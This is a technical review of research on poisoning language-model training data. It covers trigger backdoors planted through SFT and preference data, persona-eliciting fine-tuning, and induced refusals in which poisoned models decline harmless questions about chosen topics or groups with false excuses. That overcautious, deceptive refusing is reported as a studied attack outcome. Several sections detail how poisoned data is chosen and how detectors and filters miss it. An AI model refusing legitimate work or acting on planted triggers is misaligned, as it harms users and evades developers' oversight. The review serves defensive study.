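Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. PPO then uses these scores to train the language model, with a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. It scores only responses that the language model produces during training. If the model almost never answers a harmful request, PPO has very few harmful answers to reinforce, even if the reward model favours them.

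DPO works on the written responses directly:

m = β [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))]

loss = −log σ(m)

π₀ is the model before DPO and β is a constant, so m measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response. Differentiating the loss shows that each pair's pull on the weights is proportional to σ(−m). This factor starts at 0.5 for every pair. It falls towards 0 for pairs that the model has learned and rises towards 1 for pairs on which it has moved the wrong way. Clean pairs push the model towards refusing, which is the wrong way for a flipped pair. The flipped pairs therefore gain influence until the model learns to treat the trigger as an exception.

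People often attribute the strength of these attacks to the small size of post-training datasets, in which each planted example makes up a larger share. Experiments suggest that the share itself matters little. Batch size may matter more. When Souly and colleagues resumed Pythia's pretraining, each update of the weights drew on 1,024 sequences. Their fine-tuning runs on a Llama model used 32 examples per update, and Sanderson and colleagues used 16. One poisoned example therefore supplied a thirty-second or a sixteenth of an update instead of about a thousandth. (Learning rates also differ between the phases, so these fractions are only a rough guide.)

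### How many instruction examples an attack needs

Later work built on two papers from 2023. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues attacked T5, an older language model. According to Souly and colleagues, as few as 100 poisoned examples made the model treat a phrase of the attacker's choice as negative. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr poisoned preference data to plant a "universal" trigger, one that made the model comply with harmful requests on any topic. Neither paper examined how the result changes with the amount of clean data.

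Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. The data combined harmless instructions with equal numbers of two kinds of harmful questions: ordinary ones answered with refusals, and ones containing a trigger and answered harmfully. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One model, trained on 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it.

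The team fitted a curve to these results. For k poisoned examples in a dataset of n, it gives

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−q), where q = 0.86^k

According to this curve, an attack success rate (ASR) of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000, so the attacker needs about three more examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations would fit almost as well. Their caution is justified, because their equivalent curve for a different attack, on GPT-3.5-turbo, predicts that an ASR of 80% takes 32 to 37 examples, while they measured 50 to 90.

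That attack used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers to plant a trigger that switches the model from English to German. It needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, made much more difference than dataset size. With the smallest dataset, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. Getting GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests took more poisoned examples than getting Llama to do so, but the reason is unclear because OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning method.

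These counts apply to poison scattered through the data. When all the poison came first, the clean examples after it gradually weakened the backdoor, and the ASR was near zero after 100,000 of them. Poison placed at the end worked with 100 examples but not with 20. It failed altogether when the learning rate declined over the run, as it does in many training recipes, because the last updates were too small.

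The poison did not make the model noticeably worse at other tasks. Accuracy on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75% after poisoned fine-tuning, but it fell to 50% after fine-tuning without poison, so a customer who noticed the decline would have no reason to suspect an attack. Each accuracy figure comes from only 100 questions.

The experiments began with a finished assistant, so they resemble a company customizing a model more than a developer's original post-training. Olmo 3's SFT data is also more than twenty times larger than the largest dataset tested. If the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant up to that size, a hundred, or 0.004% of the data, might be enough, but nobody has tested this.

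### Flipped preferences

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* that poisoning 0.5% of the preference data is enough against DPO if the attacker selects the pairs carefully. They compare this with at least 4% for PPO, but the PPO figure comes from Rando and Tramèr, who poisoned pairs at random. With random pairs, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that DPO also needs about 4 to 5%.

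To select the pairs, they trained a model by DPO on clean data, calculated m for every pair, and flipped those with the highest values. The clean model scores the right response furthest above the wrong one in these pairs, so flipping them creates the largest possible errors, which σ(−m) weights most heavily.

The dataset was 42,537 harmlessness comparisons published by Anthropic, so 0.5% is about 212 pairs and 4% is about 1,700. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of responses from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, Llama 2 7B scored 3.42 when a selected 0.5% of pairs were flipped, 3.43 when a random 4% were flipped, and 2.26 when a random 0.5% were flipped. By this measure, flipping one selected pair had about the same effect as flipping eight random ones. After two passes, flipping the selected 0.5% had hardly any effect.

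An outsider would struggle to make the same selection, because it requires a copy of the target model and its clean training data. A substitute model may not help, since the most influential 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by only 22%, and Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. Rando and Tramèr tried a similar selection against PPO, choosing pairs with the largest gap in reward, and it did not help. DPO thus seems more vulnerable than PPO to an attacker with inside knowledge, but not to one who flips labels at random.

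Flipping labels is also much less effective without a trigger, because the flipped pairs have to change the model's behaviour on every prompt and counteract all the clean pairs. Even with careful selection, Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to flip about 25% of the pairs to match the effect of flipping 50% at random.

Results from one model do not reliably predict results from others. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one attack, they altered 3% of the preference pairs, adding a trigger to the prompt and a mention of a chosen company, politician or political issue to the preferred response. They then measured how much more often the trained model mentioned the target when the trigger was present. The average increase across four targets ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9b to 81.9 points for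 Qwen-1.5-14b.

Model size does not explain the range. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion one. In the Yi family, the larger model was more resistant.

A low score on the benchmark does not show that a model is safe. The benchmark's trigger was an ordinary sentence that fits after most questions. Llama-3-8b mentioned one company 5.6 points more often with this trigger, but over 90 points more often with a trigger that looked out of place. The choice of trigger can therefore matter as much as the choice of model, and an attacker can try several triggers.

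Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned pairs from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the target's frequency rises in a straight line with the poison rate. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change behaviour substantially, but their own equations point the other way. For the same company and model, with f as the frequency of mentions and r as the poison rate, they give

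log f = 143.37r − 7.41

Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2, so large doses have a much greater effect than small ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the frequency is only 0.07%, compared with 0.06% without poison.

In a further test, the team put the edited responses into the SFT data instead. The average increase rose from 3.6 to 86.4 points for Phi-2, a small model that had resisted the preference attack, and from 42.5 to 95.3 points for Llama-3-8b. This fits the difference between the two losses, since SFT raises the probability of the planted text, while DPO only has to widen the gap between two responses.

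### Poison in more than one step

SFT is usually followed by preference training, which can undo its effects. Sanderson and colleagues tracked backdoors through both stages in Llama-3 8B and in the 1.7B, 4B and 8B Qwen3 models. Their SFT dataset had 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which paired a harmful request with a refusal. They poisoned some of these 4,500 by adding a trigger and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer.

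Poisoning 2% of the refusals raised the attack success rate above 90%, while the models still refused almost all requests without the trigger. The poisoned set was only 90 examples, or 0.37% of the dataset, which is close to the counts that Souly and colleagues found. Their design used equal numbers of refusals and poisoned examples, which left open whether the attack would work when clean refusals were far more common. Here it worked even with 49 clean refusals for each poisoned example.

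Clean preference training then reduced the ASR to near zero in all four models, with either DPO or PPO. The team also flipped some of the preference pairs to test an attacker who can poison both steps. The table shows results for the smallest model after DPO.

| Refusals poisoned in SFT | Pairs flipped in DPO | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
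| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals used for SFT and 1% of the preference pairs used for DPO works better than poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone. Both attacks add up to 1.5%, but the two datasets differ in size. The 0.5% is about 22 refusals, and the 1% is about 425 pairs if the team used the whole Anthropic collection. The split attack would then need about 450 altered examples, compared with nearly 640 for the attack on DPO alone. Poison in SFT adds nothing unless there is also poison in DPO, although Sanderson and colleagues call the two contributions additive. The SFT poison acts more like a head start, and the backdoor did reach a high ASR in fewer training steps.

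With PPO, neither attack worked alone. Flipping 5% of the reward model's training pairs had almost no effect on a model with clean SFT, but it preserved the backdoor in larger models that had learned it in SFT. This would make sense if PPO can only reinforce responses that the model already gives. The attack failed on the smallest model even when the team flipped 10% of the pairs. Rando and Tramèr's attack on PPO had succeeded with about 4%, on different models and with different settings, so the percentage needed to attack PPO is far from settled.

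Sanderson and colleagues describe a "single-attacker illusion", in which each attack looks negligible until someone combines them. The term fits SFT and the reward model, but not DPO, since an attack through DPO alone reaches 92.8%. The attacks also need a shared trigger to strengthen each other, and they had no such effect when the team gave the two steps different triggers, as unconnected attackers would. The danger therefore comes mainly from one attacker, or a coordinated group, with access to both datasets.

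The team also concludes that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. The two-step experiments cannot establish this, because in the successful attacks the second step was poisoned from the start, which may have preserved the backdoor instead of reviving it. In a more informative three-step experiment, a reward model with 5% flipped pairs failed to bring the backdoor back after poisoned SFT and clean DPO. At least in that test, the clean step removed whatever the later poison would have needed to revive the backdoor. But a backdoor planted in DPO persisted through poisoned PPO.

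These results all concern harmful compliance, which ordinary preference data directly trains against. That data would do much less to counter a habit of recommending one company's products, so such a habit might last longer. Model size may also matter. Souly and colleagues point out that in *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, while the largest models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters.

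Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has no preference labels to flip, so Sanderson and colleagues consider it essentially immune to this kind of attack. An attacker might still tamper with the tasks or the programs that check them, but Sanderson and colleagues did not test this.

### Harmless examples that add up to something harmful

A developer could defend against most of these attacks by searching the data for harmful answers, but this would miss poisoned examples whose answers look harmless. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found that about 50 such examples were enough to make Llama models comply with harmful requests.

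*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley and colleagues, removes the harmful requests as well. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), describes fine-tuning a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds, for example by citing the telegraph as a major recent invention.

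Betley and colleagues then wrote a dataset of 90 personal details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his taste in music. No single detail is harmful or identifies him. After fine-tuning on them, the model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned, meaning it behaved badly on unrelated subjects too. The model had learned who Hitler was and what he believed during pretraining, since the 90 details could not have taught it this. Fine-tuning only had to make his persona the most likely explanation for the answers.

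The same approach can produce what Betley and colleagues call an inductive backdoor, in which neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the data. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second Terminator film. When a prompt set the year to that of the first film, in which the character is a killer, the model adopted the opposite goals.

PoisonBench contains a simpler example of a trigger that generalizes beyond the training data. Fu and colleagues poisoned preference pairs that gave one of two recent years as the current date, and the model's answers became much less helpful when it was told it was either year. They were almost as unhelpful when it was told it was one of the next two years, which had never appeared in training.

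A filter that examines one example at a time would not flag the biographical details. A developer might notice that many of them describe the same person, but only by looking at the whole dataset. It is less clear how well the persona would persist in a normal post-training dataset, where thousands of other examples show the model acting as an ordinary assistant.

### A possible attack across both phases

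The pretraining data already covered Hitler and the Terminator, but an attacker might instead plant a new character. The attacker would first publish stories and articles about, say, an invented agent who secretly serves a certain company, so that a model pretrained on them learns how the agent thinks and acts. A few post-training examples that match the agent's habits, without mentioning the company, would then lead the model to adopt the persona. Neither dataset would look especially suspicious, and the post-training set could be smaller because the model would have already learned the persona in pretraining.

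This attack is still a conjecture, and Sanderson and colleagues list the interaction between pretraining and post-training poison as future work. Its separate parts have some support. Betley and colleagues showed that harmless examples can elicit a persona from pretraining, and Hu and colleagues found that the declarations they planted affected behaviour much more after clean SFT than before it. Pretraining can therefore store something that only later training brings out.

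In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, by contrast, adding stories of bad behaviour left the model better behaved after ordinary post-training. That post-training used no poisoned data, so the experiment doesn't show what a hostile fine-tuning set would have done.

An attacker may also not need to plant documents in the pretraining data. Models already learn a great deal about major governments and companies from ordinary pretraining data, so an attacker who wanted a model to serve one of them could start with post-training. Planting documents would help mainly when the beneficiary is obscure or the persona is invented. To test this directly, researchers could train two base models that differ only in the planted documents, then count how many post-training examples it takes for the persona to appear in each.

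### Who can write to these datasets

Attacks on post-training are stronger than attacks on pretraining when first planted, but the order can reverse by the time the model is finished. A backdoor planted with 90 SFT examples made models comply with harmful requests, which Zhang and colleagues failed to achieve with 100 million poisoned tokens of pretraining text. Clean preference training then erased that backdoor, whereas the pretraining command backdoor of Hu and colleagues survived SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The strength of a post-training attack depends heavily on how much opposing training follows it.

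Whether poisoning preference data is practical depends on who the attacker is. The attacker is usually assumed to be an annotator, but Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that most of these attacks require a trigger in the prompt. An annotator who only chooses between two given responses can flip labels but cannot add a trigger. Attacks without a trigger needed about a quarter of the pairs, which in the Anthropic collection is more than 10,000, more than any single annotator is likely to label.

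Annotators who also write the prompts are in a much better position to mount an attack. If a hundred people shared the 42,537 pairs equally, each would handle about 425, or 1%. In the experiments with the smallest Qwen model, poisoning that share of the pairs, along with about 22 SFT examples, was enough for a full attack on DPO. A second annotator might catch crude flips, but an attacker could make them less obvious. In one attack, Fu and colleagues flipped pairs whose responses were similar in overall quality and differed mainly on one criterion, such as honesty. A reviewer could easily mistake such a flip for an ordinary difference of opinion.

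The publisher of a dataset has the most freedom, because it can write the prompts, the responses and the labels. Fu and colleagues note that model owners usually don't have a complete record of where their preference data came from. For an open model like Olmo 3, which relies largely on public collections of prompts, publishing a useful dataset with a hundred bad examples may be no harder than getting 250 documents past the filters of a pretraining corpus. A company that writes its own data and controls access to it would be much harder to attack.

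Carlini et al. and Graf et al. measured how planted text could reach a pretraining corpus, but there is no equivalent measurement for post-training. Souly et al. write that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less. The claim that these attacks are less practical is therefore based mostly on assumptions about how carefully companies choose and supervise their suppliers.

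Language models write much of today's post-training text, so their developers also have some influence over the models trained on it. A backdoor would probably not spread through this text, because the trigger would have to appear in the prompts. A bias without a trigger, such as the political values that Olmo 3's developers had to filter out, could spread more easily.

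## Experiments that train a model to refuse chosen topics

Induced refusal uses poisoned examples to teach a model to decline harmless questions, whereas the poisoned examples in most of the experiments so far taught a model to write something it should not. A few extra refusals look much like the ones that developers put in the training data themselves.

### Refusals on every subject

Shu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, tested an early version of this attack on three OPT base models with between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 52,000 instructions with responses, after replacing between 1% and 10% of the responses with refusals in which GPT-3.5-turbo explained why it could not answer the question. The poisoned models then gave false reasons for not answering questions that had not appeared in training. For example,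 when asked which American state is the largest, a poisoned model answered that it had no access to real-time information.

The team also tried a cruder version in which every poisoned response was the same apology. They counted only refusals that gave a reason, and the models trained on the fixed apology produced fewer of these as the poison rate rose. This count doesn't show how often the models refused without giving a reason.

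The generated refusals had an average perplexity of 3.68, slightly lower than the 3.90 of the clean responses, while the fixed apology scored 8.32. A filter that removes improbable text would therefore keep the generated refusals. Shu and colleagues also suggest that such text is easier for a language model to learn, because the model already gives it a fairly high probability.

This attack did not target any particular topic. Users would soon notice that a chatbot was bad if it made excuses on every subject.

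### Refusals on one topic

Al Mamun and colleagues trained models to refuse only chosen subjects, much as some deployed Chinese models decline political questions that other models answer. They targeted questions about men, questions about the US Democratic Party, and questions asked by gamers or lawyers. Each 10,000-example training set contained 8,500 ordinary instructions, 300 safety examples and 1,200 attack examples.

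For the first two targets, the team also copied the refused questions, swapped in another gender or party, and gave these versions normal answers. These pairs teach the model to refuse based on the subject rather than the kind of question. The team seems to count the normal answers as part of the poison, so the number of refusals may be well below 1,200.

The table shows how often the poisoned models refused. The last two columns are averages over the four attacks.

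| Model | Democratic Party | Men | Gamers | Lawyers | All targets | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 91% | 87% | 88% | 85% | 87.75% | 2.6% |
| Llama-13B | 93% | 88% | 90% | 88% | 89.75% | 2.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 93% | 88% | 90% | 91% | 90.5% | 2.0% |
| Falcon-7B | 90% | 86% | 89% | 88% | 88.25% | 2.4% |

A response counted as a refusal if it opened with a typical refusal phrase and GPT-4 found no useful information after it. On unrelated questions, the poisoned models were about as helpful as clean ones.

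These rates come from poisoning a large share of the data, 12%. With 2% poisoned, Llama2-7B refused 68% of the targeted questions. Narrower topics needed much less poison. When the team limited the refusals to a specific context, such as the Democratic Party's health policy, poisoning 0.2% of the data was enough for refusal rates of 73% in Llama2-7B and 76% in Llama3.1-8B. If the dataset still had 10,000 examples, that is 20 examples. A broad topic needs more because the model has to see refusals in many contexts before it refuses in all of them.

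Twenty examples is fewer than any successful attack in the previous section needed, but the comparison is misleading because the team trained for 100 passes through the data, whereas Shu and colleagues used three. Unlike an adapter's publisher, a data contractor can't choose the number of passes, and these experiments don't show how well the attack would work after three.

The models were also small, and the attack was the last training they received. When the team fine-tuned the poisoned Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples about cricket, its refusal rate on the four targets fell to 19–27% after 150 passes. Preference training might also weaken the refusals, especially if it rewards helpful answers on the same topic, but the team did not test this.

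In the federated version of the attack, ten participants trained a shared model on 500 examples each. One hostile participant raised the average refusal rate on the targets to 58.75%. The rate reached 66.25% when that participant also changed its loss function to count a failure to refuse a targeted question ten times as much as other errors. The hostile participant supplied a tenth of the data, which is also a large share.

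### Effects on patients and job applicants

To measure how unequally a poisoned model treats people, Al Mamun and colleagues use the demographic parity difference:

ΔDP = |share of group A with a good outcome − share of group B with a good outcome|

Suppose ten men and ten women ask a chatbot the same ten questions, and it answers three of the men and nine of the women. The difference in answer rates is |0.3 − 0.9| = 0.6, or 60 percentage points. If the chatbot refused everyone, the difference would be zero, so the measure detects discrimination but misses censorship that affects all users equally. The prompts in these experiments differed only in the group, which rules out most other explanations for a gap.

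The first application was ChatDoctor, an open-source medical chatbot that asks for a patient's ethnicity before giving advice. The team started from a poisoned adapter and then trained the model on 10,000 exchanges between patients and doctors, so the refusals had to survive this further training. With 1% poison, the chatbot refused 23% of questions from patients who said they were South Asian, and very few of the same questions from other patients. In nine other chat applications, such as career and education advice, 1% poison produced refusal rates of up to 40% for the targeted group.

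In the second application, a model first summarized a CV and then decided whether the candidate suited the job. The poison taught it to refuse to summarize the CVs of Stanford graduates, which left the second step with no qualifications to assess. With 1% poison, the system rejected 27% of suitable candidates from Stanford and 2% of the same candidates when the team changed the name of the university:

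ΔDP = |0.73 − 0.98| = 0.25

The paper's figure of about 27 points leaves out the 2%. Each of these rates comes from about 100 test cases and could be off by eight or nine points, but that error is too small to explain the gaps.

The CV system is the more worrying case because the job applicant sees an ordinary rejection, and a recruiter who reads only the final decisions would not see the refusal either. A patient who gets a refusal at least knows about it and can ask someone else.

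### Why filters and detectors miss the refusals

An output filter scans a model's responses for harmful content, which a refusal does not contain. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used one such classifier, Llama Guard 2, and had to count refusals separately by searching for typical phrases. Llama Guard 2 only classifies responses as safe or unsafe, and a refusal to discuss a political party is safe. The models that Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned likewise kept safety scores between 87 and 96.

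The team also tried defences that look for signs of poisoning inside the model. PEFTGuard, a classifier that inspects an adapter's weights, classified all ten of their test adapters as harmless, even though its training data included adapters with the same attack on other targets. It did catch adapters poisoned in more conventional ways. Another detector, which monitors the model's neurons while it processes a prompt, caught at least 98% of conventional triggers but only 5% to 13% of the induced refusals. The paper calls these low figures accuracy, but they are probably the share of refused prompts that the detector flagged, because half the test prompts were normal and a detector that flagged nothing would be 50% accurate. The team trained this detector on refusals about men and tested it on refusals about the Democratic Party, so it might do better if the defender already knew the topic.

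Filtering the training data did not help much either. The team removed the half of the examples that the model predicted worst (those with the highest loss). This removed 48% of the poison, about as much as deleting half of the examples at random would.

In federated learning, a common defence called m-Krum keeps only the updates that lie closest to most of the others. With two hostile participants out of ten, it reduced the refusal rate on questions about the Democratic Party from 95% to 92%. The hostile updates changed the shared model less than the honest ones did, so they did not stand out.

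A developer could search for the refusals by asking the model the same questions about many groups, parties and institutions, and comparing the refusal rates. This needs no access to the training data or the weights. It would find refusals only on the subjects tested, and the experiments on narrow topics suggest that the developer would have to test many.

### Why refusals are cheap to teach

Al Mamun and colleagues argue that these defences fail because a refusal requires only a small change to the model. The mathematics of preference training helps explain why.

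For a given prompt x, RLHF adjusts the model π to maximize its reward r minus the penalty for drifting from a reference model π_ref, usually the SFT model:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where both sums run over all possible responses y. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a constant λ. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

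r(y) − β [ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the best possible model:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this proof in full. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists call the result the Boltzmann distribution. Training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so a response that was already fairly probable needs less reward to become likely.

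Now suppose that a response has probability p under the reference model and that its reward exceeds that of every alternative by Δ. The formula multiplies its odds, p / (1 − p), by exp(Δ/β). To reach a probability of one half, the odds must equal 1, which requires

Δ = β · ln((1 − p) / p)

With β = 0.1, a refusal that the reference model gives 1% of the time needs

0.1 × ln 99 ≈ 0.46

A specific text with a probability of 10⁻¹² needs

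0.1 × ln 10¹² ≈ 2.76

Such a text can be ordinary. A sequence of forty tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a joint probability of about 10⁻¹².

DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers one response to another is the sigmoid of the difference in their rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) notes that this is a strong assumption. If it holds, then to match these rewards annotators would have to prefer the refusal in about 61% of comparisons and the specific text in about 94%.

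The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much easier it is to train refusals than other behaviours. The 1% is the combined probability of every possible wording of a refusal, while the 10⁻¹² is the probability of one exact text. An attacker who wants to damage a political party's reputation could use any critical answer. If 1% of the reference model's answers about the party are already critical, raising that share to half also takes a reward advantage of 0.46. Under the formula, the required advantage is therefore smaller for anything the model already does occasionally, not just refusing.

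Experiments with backdoors fit this reading. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four chat models with five kinds of trigger and several goals. On average, the triggers produced a refusal on 82% to 90% of prompts, but a chosen positive or negative sentiment on only 33% to 57%. With the best trigger for each goal, however, the two rates differed by less than five percentage points in three of the four models. Compliance with harmful requests was about as easy to plant as refusal, at 84% to 90%, although chat models are supposed to resist such requests. But the models already complied with 11% to 84% of the harmful test requests before the attack, so the behaviour was not rare.

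The starting probability of 1% for refusals may be high, because the unpoisoned models in the same tests refused between 0% and about 1% of the harmless prompts. A refusal with a probability of 0.1% would need a reward advantage of 0.69, still only a quarter of what the specific text needs.

### The argument from drift

Al Mamun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They ask how far a model has to drift from the reference before a group of responses reaches a chosen share α. The smallest possible KL divergence is

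D(α, p) = α ln(α / p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α) / (1 − p))

For a share of one half, this divergence is 1.61 when p is 0.01 and 13.1 when p is 10⁻¹². *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with unreliable rewards, shows that the slope of the divergence is the change in the log odds. The slope at one half, multiplied by β, is the reward advantage calculated above.

They also claim that teaching a new kind of answer requires at least as large a change to the model as teaching a refusal, because the relative probabilities of the new answers may also have to change. According to their proposition, this holds if refusals start out at least as probable as the new answers, or if the new answers' relative probabilities have to change at all. The second condition is too weak. Suppose refusals have a probability of 0.0001 and slanted answers a probability of 0.1. Raising refusals to one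 half requires a change of 3.91 and raising slanted answers to one half requires 0.51, so slanted answers still require the smaller change unless adjusting their relative probabilities adds more than 3.4. The comparison depends mainly on the starting probabilities, as does the reward formula.

The supporting experiment has a similar weakness. The team fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 100 prompts, once with refusals and once with answers the model was not expected to produce. The refusals required smaller weight updates. This confirms that improbable text takes more training, but it provides little evidence about a mild slant that the model might have produced anyway.

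### What the formula assumes

The formula describes preference training, so the figures of 0.46 and 2.76 do not apply to the experiments by Al Mamun and colleagues. They used SFT, which has neither a reward nor a penalty for drift. A model still starts SFT with a lower loss on a probable response than on an improbable one, which is consistent with the failure of the filter that removed high-loss examples.

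The formula also depends on the direction in which training measures drift. The usual "reverse" KL divergence averages over the responses of the new model, so it heavily penalizes a model that often writes what the reference almost never wrote. "Forward" KL averages over the responses of the reference model instead. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how reinforcement learning narrows a model's range of strategies, shows that under forward KL the required reward advantage stays bounded however improbable the response is. Repeating the calculation for a share of one half gives

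Δ = 2β(1 − 2p)

With β = 0.1, this is 0.196 for the refusal and 0.2 for the specific text. The refusal's advantage almost disappears.

The derivation also assumes that training finds the optimum, so it often understates how hard it is to teach improbable responses. Unlike DPO, PPO learns only from the model's own samples, where a refusal with a probability of 1% would appear about once in a hundred samples and the specific text about once in a trillion.

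The reward advantage needed also depends on the reference model. If poisoned SFT data raised the probability of refusal from 1% to 20% before preference training, the advantage needed would fall from 0.46 to 0.14. This may be why poison in SFT acted as a head start in the experiments of Sanderson and colleagues. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) recommends that developers who lack the original SFT model create a reference by training on the preferred responses. If some of those responses are planted refusals, a single poisoned dataset would both make the reference model more likely to refuse and train the final model to prefer refusals.

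Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately, but a model uses the same weights for all of them. Raising the probability of refusal on one topic can therefore raise it on others, which the attacker has to prevent. In the federated experiment with two hostile participants, the model also refused 13% of questions on other topics. The attackers reduced this to 2% by changing their loss function.

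### The refusal direction

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and, separately, for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. They call the resulting list of numbers the refusal direction, and found one in each of 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

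Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they had refused before. Poisoned data may therefore only have to connect a new topic to the refusal mechanism that safety training has already built into a chat model, rather than teach the model how to refuse.

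Al Mamun and colleagues looked for such a connection in a poisoned Llama2-7B, but their test cannot show one. They compared activations on prompts about the Democratic Party, which the model refused, with activations on prompts about other topics, which it answered. The resulting direction could represent refusal, the Democratic Party, or both, because even an unpoisoned model would have different activations for different topics. They also describe the direction as new, but if refusal is easy to train, as has been argued, we would expect poisoning to use the model's existing refusal direction. A better test would find that direction in the clean model using ordinary harmful and harmless requests, then check whether poisoning makes questions about the party activate it. If removing the direction also restored the answers, the evidence for a connection would be fairly strong.

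*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a different direction for each, which complicates the idea of a single direction. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals in which the model claims to lack an ability, the kind of excuse that Shu and colleagues often planted. Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. The categories also shared a core of internal features. An attacker could therefore choose the most believable excuse and probably still benefit from the shared mechanism.

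Models also seem to represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes earlier work in which a model still represented a request as harmful after a jailbreak had stopped it from refusing. A model trained to refuse a chosen topic might do the reverse and refuse requests that it doesn't represent as harmful. If so, a developer could search for prompts that activate the refusal direction but not the harmfulness direction, without guessing the censored topic in advance. The search would still need prompts on that topic, which could come from ordinary users' questions.

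## Experiments that remove material from the pretraining corpus

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, while omitting material from the pretraining corpus is meant to keep the model from learning it at all. The researchers who have tested omission want to keep dangerous knowledge out of models that anyone can download. Some of their results depend on the kind of knowledge removed, so not all of them apply to a government that wants people to forget an event.

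### Filtering out a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on biology that could help someone build a weapon, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. A language model listed the key terms in 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program searched the training corpus for these terms. About 92% of the documents in the corpus passed this search and were kept without further checks. A small classifier could judge the rest by their meaning, so that ordinary health advice would not be removed for mentioning pathogens. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

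For the first 500 billion tokens, the team removed every document that the key terms had flagged, 8.4% of the total, from the training data of both filtered models. For the last 50 billion tokens, a midtraining stage, a "strong" filter again removed every flagged document, while a "weak" filter removed only those that the classifier confirmed. The classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents.

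O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A program that always picks the longest answer gets 46% of them right, and the unfiltered model had only reached about 50%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models scored at about chance. On multiple choice, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a post-training method that teaches a model to scramble its own activations on a subject, lowered scores further. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general benchmarks, so a customer who compared models by their overall scores would not notice that a subject was missing.

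The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge. The team fine-tuned them on scientific text about the filtered subject for 10,000 steps (305 million tokens) and judged them more than ten times as resistant as models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores, which is good evidence that filtering had prevented them from learning the subject.

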